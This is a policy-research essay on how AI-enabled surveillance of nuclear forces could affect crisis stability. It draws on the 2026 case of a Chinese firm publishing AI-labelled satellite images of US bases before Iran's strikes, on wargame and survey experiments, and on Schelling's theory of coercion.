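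China has also relied on forces that might not survive an attack. It kept its mobile DF-31 missiles in service even though *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) concluded that their survival was "not guaranteed" if the United States attacked with its huge nuclear arsenal. Li, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also doubted that a proposed American radar system could track the missiles continuously.

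Vulnerable countries may have been counting on their rivals' restraint. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this was partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack.

These cases show that vulnerability doesn't automatically make a government fire first, but they are weaker evidence about disclosure during a crisis. The Soviet Union had years to change how it used its submarines, and the Maritime Strategy was published in peacetime. The Berlin crisis is a closer comparison, but in 1961 the United States could not have tracked mobile launchers hour by hour.

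Governments can also respond to vulnerability in dangerous ways without starting a war. Most accounts suggest that the Soviet Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. He expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems, so making a rival less confident in those forces could lead it to automate more.

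There have also been too few serious nuclear crises to show that the risk is low. If each crisis had a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through ten crises without a nuclear war would still be about 60 percent.

### One sensor, two missions

B may think A is looking for B's nuclear weapons when A is only interested in B's conventional forces. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, identifies eight features of surveillance technology that can increase the risk of escalation. The examples in the last column apply them to a disclosure during a crisis.

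| Risk factor | What the technology does | How B might react |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Helps A anticipate what B will do | B fears that A will act on a forecast |
| Preemptive | Helps A stop B before it finishes an action | B hurries to move its launchers |
| Action-enabling | Gives A new military options | B assumes that A will use its position data for an attack |
| Intrusive | Enters B's territory, airspace or networks | B treats the surveillance as an attack |
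| Destructive | Disables or damages B's systems | B thinks A is trying to cut off its nuclear forces |
| Clandestine | Gives A an advantage that depends on secrecy | B wonders what else A is hiding |
| Vulnerable | Can be blocked or destroyed by B | B shoots down or jams the sensor |
| Dual-use | Serves both conventional and nuclear missions | B can't tell which forces A is watching |

Submarines are an example of the dual-use problem. B may keep its attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, in the same port as those carrying nuclear missiles. If A reveals that its underwater drones are watching the port, it may only want to show that it can protect its own ships, but B can't tell which submarines the drones are following.

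A may not know either whether it has tracked B's nuclear-missile submarines, because passive sonar can't reliably distinguish them from non-nuclear ones (Finabel, 2026). A would then find it hard to promise honestly that it had left B's nuclear forces alone.

A country may object to a sensor even when the sensor has a plausible defensive purpose. The United States deployed the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea to intercept North Korean missiles. According to Hersman and colleagues, China feared that the system's radar could also gather information about Chinese missile tests and weaken China's nuclear deterrent. North Korea might be even more suspicious. If it believed that the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might see any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever the aircraft's mission.

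The risk factors can also make each other worse. A drone over B's territory is intrusive, and B may be more willing to shoot it down because there is no pilot to kill. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. The United States reportedly prepared strikes on Iranian military sites before President Trump called them off at the last minute. If A sends a drone to confirm where B's nuclear launchers are, B has a stronger reason to shoot it down, and if it does, A may think B is trying to hide preparations for an attack.

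Surveillance of nuclear forces can also calm a crisis. Hersman and colleagues point out that it can confirm a country is keeping a promise not to attack, and reduce the fear of a surprise attack. But this only works if each side can still see what the other is doing, and revealing a capability may give B a reason to jam or destroy A's satellites.

Some satellites, such as those in the US Space-Based Infrared System, detect missile launches both to support conventional operations and to warn of nuclear attack. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war, China should consider acting against American early-warning satellites to help its regional missiles get past missile defenses. If China did so, Washington might conclude that a Chinese nuclear attack was about to begin, and it would have fewer working satellites to check with.

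## When a company publishes the pictures: US forces and the Iran war of 2026

Most of the disclosures described so far came from governments. In February 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite pictures of American aircraft, ships and air defences gathering around Iran, with labels from its AI software. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran then fired missiles and drones at several of the bases in the pictures.

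### What MizarVision posted, and when

Accounts of the first release differ, partly because the company used two social networks. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, it joined X in January and first posted there on 24 February. It had been active on Weibo, a Chinese network, for much longer. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima dated the company's analyses of two American aircraft carriers to at least 2025.

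The posts about the coming war multiplied in the last week of February:

- **24 February:** Patriot air defence batteries at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia
- **26 February:** the carriers Gerald R. Ford and Abraham Lincoln, and aircraft on the island of Diego Garcia
- **27 February:** dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan, and eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda air base in Israel
- **28 February:** Patriot batteries around al-Udeid air base in Qatar, and the route of a patrol aircraft that the company thought was protecting the Lincoln

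Zwartz and Calderwood (2026), in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, reported for Australia's ABC News that the company had posted pictures of Prince Sultan at least half a dozen times that week. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), however, the war began about 24 hours after the first posts identifying US forces at the base. The letter cites FlightGlobal, but FlightGlobal counts the 24 hours from the post about F-22s in Israel. Posts about Prince Sultan had already been on Weibo for at least four days.

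The build-up was public knowledge. On 28 January, President Trump had announced on social media that a "massive Armada" led by the Lincoln was heading to Iran, and EBU Spotlight's *U.S. Armada* soon explained how to track it. MizarVision added details, such as the number of aircraft of each type at each base and the locations of the batteries protecting them.

### What the software did

MizarVision, which operates no satellites, uses software to find and label military objects in other companies' satellite images. The company also uses the position signals that aircraft and ships broadcast, which is how it followed the patrol aircraft from Bahrain out over the Arabian Sea. International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reported that work which used to take intelligence agencies hours now took minutes.

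A trained person could count eleven fighters on a runway without AI. The software matters more for searching thousands of images, and a handful of good pictures on Weibo can't show how well it does that. The Wall Street Journal could not verify MizarVision's claims. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites someone in China's private defence industry who said that MizarVision had no real-time access to American imaging sources and that it differed from Western firms by tracking the US military specifically.

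Some of the industry's claims look inflated. MizarVision says on its website that it followed American preparations for the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", yet the operation seems to have surprised Beijing. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou firm, released what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers during the first attacks on Iran. American officials doubted that the firm could intercept them, and it later deleted the recording.

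### Whose satellites took the pictures

The company won't say where particular images came from. On 26 February, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Chinese research group that monitors US deployments, said most of the original images were American and European. Its director, Hu Bo of Peking University, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the pictures had not come from Chinese satellites. He had checked them against public orbital data, much as a graduate student did with the picture Trump tweeted in 2019. Hu also thought the pictures were as sharp as those from Western satellites.

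MizarVision told the South China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese suppliers. On 13 March, it celebrated its fifth anniversary by announcing that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s at an Israeli base for the first time. If the company meant the February pictures, either it or Hu is wrong.

The two big American suppliers deny involvement. Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities, and Planet Labs says it checked the images in the wartime posts and found that its satellites had not taken them. The select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, pointed to the European company Airbus. In his letter of 13 April to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he described a simulation of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours. In the simulation, at least one of them could have photographed Prince Sultan in daylight during two windows of about ten hours each.

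Windows that long cover most of the day, so an Airbus satellite would have had an opportunity to take the picture, regardless of who did. Airbus said the letter contained many inaccuracies. Fox News noted in *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack* that the letter doesn't establish how MizarVision got the images, which can pass through several resellers.

### The company's links to the Chinese state

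The Chinese government owns 5.5 percent of MizarVision, according to business listings cited by Zwartz and Calderwood. Bethany Allen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told them this is a small stake by Chinese standards, because so much public money reaches private firms through investment funds. The company also holds a certificate that firms need to supply the Chinese military, so it may be a contractor. Neither the stake nor the certificate shows that an official told the company to publish anything.

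China's foreign ministry told ABC News that the images came from open sources and that releasing them was "a routine market practice". But China censors social media heavily, and the posts stayed up for months, so the authorities at least tolerated them. Michael Dahm, an American specialist in Chinese aerospace, said that if the company kept giving its pictures away, he would suspect somebody was paying for it. He had not seen the US intelligence on the company.

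### Pictures followed by strikes

To show that a post caused a strike, an investigator would need evidence that Iranian planners had the picture, that it was recent enough to use, and that it affected what they aimed at. Most of the public evidence concerns the order in which the posts and strikes happened.

| Place | What MizarVision posted | What happened later | Public evidence that the post was used |
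|---|---|---|---|
| Prince Sultan, Saudi Arabia | Patriots on 24 February, aircraft on 27 February, later updates | Iran struck within 48 hours of the 27 February post, and again in March | A US intelligence assessment, described by unnamed officials |
| Al-Udeid, Qatar | Patriots on 28 February | Iran attacked with missiles and drones | Sequence, and the same general assessment |
| THAAD missile defence site, Jordan | Radars and launchers | Iran targeted it in retaliation | Sequence, and the same general assessment |

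The assessment comes from a source in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, who told ABC News in April that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the posts. The source said the material "would have aided" the Guards' choice of targets, and that equipment identified in the pictures had clearly become a target. A US official in Australia separately confirmed the assessment, but the US government has not published its evidence. The Wall Street Journal wrote in April that it could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery.

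Moolenaar's letter focuses on 27 March, when Iran hit Prince Sultan, wounded at least twelve Americans, damaged at least five refuelling tankers and destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft. MizarVision had labelled E-3s and tankers there a month earlier. This match is weak evidence that the pictures guided the attack. Iran would have wanted to hit these aircraft anyway, because they are among the most valuable at any base, and a month-old picture is a poor guide to where to aim because aircraft move. Iran also hit so many targets that some overlap with the company's posts was almost certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions an NBC News report citing research that counted 100 targets across 11 bases.

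Iran had other sources too. *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guards had bought a Chinese-built satellite and may have used it for a strike on Prince Sultan on 14 March. China denied the report, according to SOFX's *Iran Used Chinese Satellites to Target U.S. Bases*. Russia was reportedly supplying Iran with targeting information.

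The Hudson Institute argues that by March Iran was launching less but choosing its targets better, aiming at radars, tankers and communications, which suggests outside help. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify who helped.

The strongest evidence of Chinese help concerns images delivered privately. On 17 July, Iranian missiles hit sleeping quarters at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which US officials said Iran had obtained sharp images of the base from Chinese entities before and after the attack. The officials didn't name the suppliers or accuse Beijing of direct involvement. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, officials thought Iran's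 accuracy had improved over the summer, after many early strikes missed important targets. MizarVision's posts had been available since the first day of the war, so they alone can't explain the improvement.

AI's role in Iran's targeting is even less clear. In December, The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) described CNBC's reporting on a Chinese image-analysis model linked to a satellite that Iran had reportedly used to watch US bases. The records don't establish that Iran used the model.

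### How Washington responded

The US government could not take down posts on Weibo, so it tried to limit the supply of pictures. By late March, American companies were holding back sharp images of the Middle East for weeks, according to TWZ's *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike*. In early April, Planet said that Washington had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict zone indefinitely, and Planet backdated its own restrictions to 9 March. The restrictions had eased at least partly by July, when Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported on newly released Planet images.

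Chinese operators had no such limits, and state media put the number of Chinese commercial imaging satellites in orbit at more than 640. Bill Greer, co-founder of a nonprofit satellite service, told the Wall Street Journal that Iran was still getting its data while the public was "getting cut out". He also worried about selective release, since people trust satellite pictures even when somebody has chosen them to show only part of what happened. The American restrictions made this worse by removing images that journalists would have used to check Chinese and Iranian ones.

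On 8 May, the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* accuses The Earth Eye of providing satellite imagery to Iran, but accuses MizarVision only of publishing "open-source images" of US military activity. The third company, the satellite operator Chang Guang, had collected pictures of US and allied sites to support Iranian requests, according to a US government editorial published by VOA. The department used a legal provision on assistance to Iran, so it was treating publication as a form of assistance, but it did not allege that MizarVision had dealt with Iran directly.

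The sanctions had little visible effect on the companies' publicity. MizarVision put the American notice in a recruitment advertisement. In June, Chang Guang released pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters and called them "routine satellite news", as Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*.

### A message, help or an advertisement

Dennis Wilder, a former senior CIA official, suspected that the pictures were a message from Beijing. Three days before the war, he asked whether China was trying to prove its intelligence capabilities after failing to detect the operation against Maduro. The company's new X account fits that idea. It first posted as the build-up around Iran was getting under way, and because X is blocked in China, the account is meant for foreigners. But if Hu is right about the satellites, the pictures were poor proof of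 Chinese capabilities, because they showed only that a Chinese firm could label photographs that Western companies had taken.

Labelled pictures of air defence batteries would be useful to Iran, but posting them publicly is a clumsy way to help because the Americans can see them too. Hegseth said in March that adversaries were giving Iran information they shouldn't and that "ultimately we move things around". Private deliveries, like the ones US officials described in July, would not warn the target. MizarVision also showed an Iranian drone carrier on 2 February and, according to the Deccan Herald, a Revolutionary Guards building that American and Israeli strikes had flattened. A company working only for Iran would have had little reason to publish either.

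Advertising explains the range of subjects better than signalling by Beijing does. Besides US bases, MizarVision posted about an Australian frigate, a Taiwanese chip factory and a new hangar at an air base in Pakistan, a close partner of China. In June, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *Chinese AI firm exposes Pakistani defence installations and assets* (2026) that a Chinese AI company had published tracking information on Pakistani bases and naval forces. It is hard to see what message Beijing would want to send by exposing Pakistan. Pekingnology later argued in *The Select Committee on China Finds Something to Like in Pekingnology* that the company's silence about its suppliers was part of the marketing, because it let people imagine that MizarVision had remarkable satellites of its own. Dahm's objection that giving things away is bad business applies less to a young company looking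 for investors, recruits and military contracts.

These motives can also coexist. Song Zhongping, a former instructor in the Chinese military, said the tracking "demonstrates capability and is advertising". The company could have been chasing attention while officials let it continue because they liked the result, and Iran could have used the pictures without anyone in China intending it. This combination is an inference, but it fits the public evidence best because it requires no secret order and explains both the odd choice of subjects and the censors' inaction. According to Gültekin Karahacıoğlu (2026) of Turkey's Anadolu news agency, even in September, when US intelligence had much more evidence of Chinese help to Iran, CNN's sources could not say whether Beijing had ordered that help or just tolerated it.

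### A sender that Beijing can disown

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Post that the Chinese state can benefit from private companies' work and disclaim credit or blame for it, even when the companies act at its direction. When American officials raised the imagery behind the July strike, their Chinese counterparts rejected the allegation and demanded evidence. Providing that evidence might have meant exposing American sources, so Beijing risked little by denying the allegation.

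International law only partly closes this gap. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, notes that the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space. But MizarVision works on the ground with other companies' pictures. Villanueva would judge such a firm by what it supplies, its links to the state, how closely it tailors its products to a war, who gets them, what it knows about their use and, above all, whether an army builds them into its operations. In MizarVision's case, those facts are disputed. Deniability also puts companies at risk, because a state that can't prove a government is responsible may treat the company's satellites or ground stations as military targets.

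If Beijing did want to send a message, using a company weakened it. Suppose American analysts initially put the chance that Beijing was directing the firm at 20 percent. They would expect such posts 90 percent of the time if it was, and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't, since any imagery start-up would want to cover the biggest military story in the world. After seeing the posts, they should raise their estimate only to 27 percent (0.18 divided by 0.66). The posts also came with no demand or promise, so even an analyst who was certain that Beijing had sent them could have read them as a warning not to attack Iran, a boast about tracking US forces near Taiwan, or an attempt to recover from the embarrassment over Venezuela.

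The use of commercial images weakens the message further. FlightGlobal points out that, unlike pictures from spy satellites, they reveal nothing sensitive about a government's equipment, which is also why Washington used them before Russia invaded Ukraine. The posts revealed nothing about China's own military satellites. But a disclosure that risks so little is also weak evidence of strength. Dahm told ABC News that a person with a laptop and a credit card can now order a picture of almost anywhere on Earth. An American planner could learn from the posts that aircraft parked in the open are visible, but not how quickly the Chinese military could find them, or whether it could do so once Western suppliers stopped selling images.

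### Did the exposure affect the attack?

The posts did not prevent the attack, though one might have expected them to, because an attacker should expect to lose more by striking first without surprise. But Washington had already given up much of its surprise by announcing the fleet, presumably because it wanted Iran to see it.

The pictures could also have hastened the attack. An enemy gains more by striking first when it knows where tankers and radar aircraft are parked, so a US commander who saw them on Weibo had a reason to move them or use them soon. FlightGlobal reported a gap of 24 hours between the F-22 post and the first strikes, but this is weak evidence that the post affected the timing. The company posted on most days that week, so any starting date would have closely followed a post, and an operation involving two carriers and bases in several countries takes far longer than a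 day to prepare.

Pictures of eleven F-22s in Israel gave Iranian leaders reason to think an attack was more likely, and the labelled bases gave them targets. According to the theory of first-strike stability, both changes should have made striking first more tempting, yet Iran waited and then retaliated. It may have expected to lose too much by starting a war with the United States, or hoped until the end that Trump was bluffing. Its leaders had also been reading about the armada for a month, so the posts may not have much changed how likely they thought an attack was.

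The exposure most likely had no effect on the decision to attack, though it may have affected where American commanders put their aircraft. They take public tracking seriously. In 2025, before bombing Iran's nuclear sites, the Pentagon sent a group of B-2 bombers west over the Pacific to mislead people watching flight data, while the real strike force flew east.

Iranian records could show which pictures the Revolutionary Guards had and when they had them. MizarVision's correspondence could show who bought the images and whether any official asked for the posts. The most useful fact for explaining the attack would be the date of Trump's order. If he gave the order before 24 February, the burst of posts in the final week can't have prompted it.

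## What crisis exercises and experiments show

The Iran war happened only once, so nobody can check how it would have gone without MizarVision's pictures. In an exercise or experiment, researchers can give the same invented crisis to many people and change one fact for some of them. The players know that nobody will die, so they may be bolder or calmer than real leaders. But their choices can still show how people reason about surveillance, especially if some of them play the side being watched by a rival.

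### Choosing sensors in 2019

Hersman and colleagues, who drew up the eight risk factors for surveillance technology, also tested their ideas in exercises with the University of California, Berkeley. Nearly 150 people took part in eight sessions between February and October 2019. Participants ranged from young nuclear scholars to policy experts with long experience of government. Some sessions took place at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a submarine base.

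Five sessions used a crisis over Taiwan, set in 2024. China demands that Taiwan withdraw its navy from the Taiwan Strait, American ships near the island have trouble with satellite navigation, and several American satellites stop sending pictures. The other three used a Korean crisis in which fighting has already begun. North Korea has taken 50 South Korean marines hostage, and its troops hold a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea.

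In each session, a technical team proposed sensors and targets for them. A policy team, playing senior officials who advise the president, then voted on every proposal. The technical team could answer questions but not vote. The policy teams voted as follows:

| Option | Approved, Taiwan | Approved, Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| AI analysis tools | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
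| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Underwater drones | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Spying through unknown software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Small sensors placed on the ground | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Some of these counts are doubtful. Hersman and colleagues' table lists one approval in three votes on crewed aircraft in the Korean scenario, but they write in the text that policy teams never approved them. They also write that nets of underwater drones were approved three times out of four in that scenario, but in the table underwater drones of any kind came up only three times.

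Most approvals came with conditions. Drones had to stay out of the rival's airspace, and one group wanted a diplomatic message to accompany the small satellites. Policy teams wanted the AI tools tested before the crisis and used by operators who already had high confidence in the software. They were willing to share the results with allies but not the methods.

The high approval rate for AI might be partly luck. Policy teams approved 31 of 50 drone proposals, or 62 percent. If they had been as likely to approve each AI proposal, they would have passed at least eight out of nine about 9 percent of the time. But they may also have approved more AI proposals because they worried most about sensors that entered a rival's territory, and software that analyses pictures at home doesn't cross any border.

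A rival might rank the options differently. A drone near the coast is one aircraft that the rival can avoid or shoot down, whereas good software might search all of the rival's hiding places. The players may therefore have thought AI was safe for a reason that would not reassure China or North Korea. The exercises can't settle this because everyone played the American side.

### Sensors as messages

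The technical teams, which thought mainly about what each sensor could collect, found some of the policy teams' choices "irrational". The policy teams often talked more about what a sensor would signal. They usually preferred visible sensors, which could show resolve as well as gather information, and worried that discovering a hidden one would alarm the rival.

Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone while the exercises were under way. In the next session, the policy team decided that the United States should send crewed, non-stealth aircraft into the disputed area near China before sending drones, because China might find it too easy to shoot at an aircraft with nobody in it. Technical teams almost always advised against crewed aircraft, because drones could collect nearly all the same information at less risk. Hersman and colleagues suspect that news of the shootdown influenced the policy team.

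Policy teams were less worried about using underwater drones, reasoning that a government could deny losing one and would face less public pressure to retaliate. But they usually kept these drones away from sensitive targets, because a rival might not be able to tell whether the drones were armed.

Players were most cautious about spying on command systems. Nobody could find a good way to watch a rival's conventional command network without also seeming to watch its nuclear one, and groups often rejected such spying even when they badly needed to know what the rival's leaders were planning. Players were bolder in the Korean scenario, where one argued that it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about North Korea's nuclear forces.

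Hersman and Stadler (2019), in *When Is More Actually Less?*, warned that too much caution could leave leaders to "fly blind" in a crisis. They also questioned whether American officials know what their rivals would find provocative. For example, the players worried less about flying over areas that China had only recently claimed, but China might object just as strongly to those flights. They thought China had probably not worked out its own red lines for such new technology.

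The votes record what Americans expected to be provocative. Hersman and colleagues designed the sessions to prompt discussion, not to produce replicable statistics. They assumed that the AI would work and asked players whether to use it, not whether to tell the rival about it.

### Learning that the rival has a way in

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put some players closer to the rival's position. They ran the same wargame with 580 people in 115 teams, in countries including the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts.

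Each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State, which was in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State seizes a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, it invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons.

Schneider and colleagues randomly gave teams different information about two secrets. Some teams had an "exploit", a way to break into Other State's nuclear command network and prevent a launch. Some had a "vulnerability", an intelligence report that Other State could do the same to them. The two descriptions used almost the same words, and both gave a high chance of success without making clear how long the effect would last.

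| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, even though they had just learned that a rival might be able to disable their nuclear forces. In the second scenario, they were also the least likely to go on alert. This suggests that fear alone does not make governments strike first, since it should have made these teams the most dangerous. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. One had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

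This is some of the best evidence against the idea that exposure leads directly to a first strike. But some vulnerable teams protected themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch, which made an accident more likely. One team that had both secrets ordered its commanders to retaliate even if Other State attacked only the command network, and planned to let Other State know about the order.

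The restraint may also depend on the kind of weakness. A break-in would have stopped the team's missiles from launching, so players had reason to doubt that a first strike would work, and one gave this as the reason for not trying. A launcher that a rival has found can still fire until the rival destroys it, so its owner has a reason to fire early that these players did not have. The later article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that network structure also matters, because highly centralised command can create incentives to escalate deliberately.

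The players also learned about their weakness from their own intelligence service rather than from Other State, so they didn't have to ask why a rival was revealing it now, and the news came with no demand or promise.

### The temptation to use an advantage

Teams with an exploit were more aggressive. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. More than 30 percent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

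The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about counterforce, meaning attacks on Other State's nuclear weapons or its ability to launch them. Of these, 20 relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks, and only 4 planned to attack without it. Schneider and colleagues connect this result to the problem of the closing window. The result also gives a rival some reason to fear that a government that reveals its surveillance only to deter will be more willing to attack if the crisis worsens.

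However, 21 percent is only around six teams if the four groups were about the same size. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be. Even then, most teams were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and one player who argued for using them reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

### When the rival has AI

In early 2023, CSIS researchers randomly varied how much players knew about the use of AI across a rival great power's security institutions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the strategies of the players, who had at least ten years of experience in national security.

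The result suggests that experienced officials may not change course just because they hear that a rival is good at AI. But this information is more like a conference speech than a photograph of a hidden launcher, because it doesn't tell players that the rival has found their forces. It is also hard to run enough wargames to rule out a modest effect.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested a much more specific announcement on people in Britain, the country it was meant to frighten. They surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

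All participants first read a vague version of Putin's warning. They then read a version in which he threatened a nuclear attack if NATO ignored him. Some participants were told that he had given the order to the Russian military, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of Parliament read both the military and AI versions.

In the first public survey, people who read about the AI system put the chance of a nuclear attack 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They also rated an accidental nuclear attack 13 points more likely. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 percent of those who read about the ordinary threat. In the second survey, which used milder wording, people still found the AI threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to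 defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

Members of Parliament, by contrast, put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent whether or not AI was involved, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The second explanation resembles Kurizaki's argument that leaders give way more readily when doing so is less humiliating.

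These results suggest that an AI capability can affect a target's choices without changing its best guess about the danger. But the experiment was about AI that launches weapons, not AI that finds them. Every participant, including those given the vague warning, read that Russian radar and satellites could detect a NATO attack, so the survey couldn't measure the effect of Russian sensing.

The scenario also left participants with much less uncertainty than a government would usually face when it hears a claim about AI-enabled sensing. They read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the AI version, that the system was switched on. The surveys also measured whether a threat made people less willing to defend Estonia, but did not measure support for dispersing Britain's nuclear weapons or striking first.

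### Commercial pictures and public opinion

In 2018, President Trump said that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news organisations published commercial satellite pictures of 13 hidden North Korean missile bases. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) used survey experiments to study how such pictures affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. It found that commercial images could change people's opinions and strengthen or weaken the effect of government statements, depending on what the images showed.

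Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private researchers used commercial images in 2021 to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. It had probably known about the silos already, but could now discuss them without revealing its own sources. The article also suggests that Washington may have kept quiet earlier to avoid public pressure for a more confrontational policy.

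This helps explain why a company like MizarVision can affect a crisis even when both governments already know what its pictures show. Once the public has seen them, leaders may find it harder to settle the matter privately. But the experiments measured public opinion, so they don't show what a rival's military staff would conclude about the capability behind a picture, or whether its leaders would expect an attack.

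### Finding someone to play the rival

American researchers can't easily recruit Chinese generals or Russian presidential advisers, so some have tried using AI models instead. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* describes a wargame about an Arctic crisis in which an AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. The AI produced coherent moves that put realistic pressure on the human players. But it was poor at imitating the psychology of particular leaders, a country's strategic culture and friction between institutions, all of which we would need to understand to predict how Moscow would interpret a disclosure.

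In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Crises escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible, which fits the worry that convincing evidence of strength can be dangerous. But Claude managed escalation rather like an experienced human leader, while GPT tended to be too optimistic, so a simulation in which one of them played China's leaders might reflect the model's tendencies more than China's likely behavior.

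No published experiment has put players in charge of one side in a crisis, told them that a rival's AI has found their forces, and measured whether they back down, disperse their weapons or attack. Nor has anyone tested whether such players react differently to a single finding than to proof of a repeatable capability, or to a private briefing than to a public announcement. Jensen and colleagues studied when to reveal a secret capability in a crisis, but they used formal models and historical cases, not players.

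Such an experiment would have to be large, because the most dangerous reactions are probably rare. Suppose 10 percent of teams attack when they are told nothing about the rival's AI, and 20 percent attack when they are told about it. Researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With five players per team, that makes 2,000 people, more than three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. A survey could reach that many people more cheaply, but someone answering alone for a few minutes is a poor substitute for a cabinet debating whether its missiles will survive.

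## Attaching a believable promise not to attack

The wargame teams that learned a rival could disable their missiles received no demand or offer with the news. In a real crisis, a government that reveals its surveillance usually wants the rival to do something. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling argued that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target also believes "And if you stop I won't". Otherwise the target gains nothing by stopping. He thought it was harder to make a rival withdraw than to make it stay put, because the rival must also believe that one concession won't lead to another demand.

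### Why surveillance weakens the promise

The earlier comparison of striking and waiting used one number, q, for the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack. Schelling's argument needs two. Let q₁ be the chance that A attacks if B refuses its demand, and q₂ the chance that A attacks if B gives way. S is still B's loss from being hit first, and c is what B loses by giving way. Refusing costs B q₁S on average, and giving way costs c + q₂S, so B prefers to give way only if

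(q₁ − q₂)S > c.

If a threat raises both chances by the same amount, B is no more likely to comply, however frightened it is.

Suppose that B would lose 100 if A attacked (S), 20 from the concession itself if B gave way (c), and 60 if B struck first. B thinks the chance of an attack is 50 percent if it refuses and 10 percent if it gives way. Its expected loss is therefore 50 from refusing and 30 from giving way, so it gives way. Then A reveals that it can find B's launchers, and B's estimates of the chance of an attack rise to 70 percent if it refuses and 55 percent if it gives way. B now expects to lose 70 by refusing and 75 by giving way, so striking first, with a loss of 60, becomes its best choice.

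The second estimate rises so much because complying wouldn't hide B's launchers again. A's list of positions will be out of date within hours, but A will still have the software that produced it. Compliance may make B's launchers easier to hit if A demands that they return to their garrisons. A also has no way to show B that it has stopped looking.

The promise doesn't have to be perfect, though. In this example, B does better by giving way than by striking first as long as it thinks the chance of an attack after it complies is below 40 percent.

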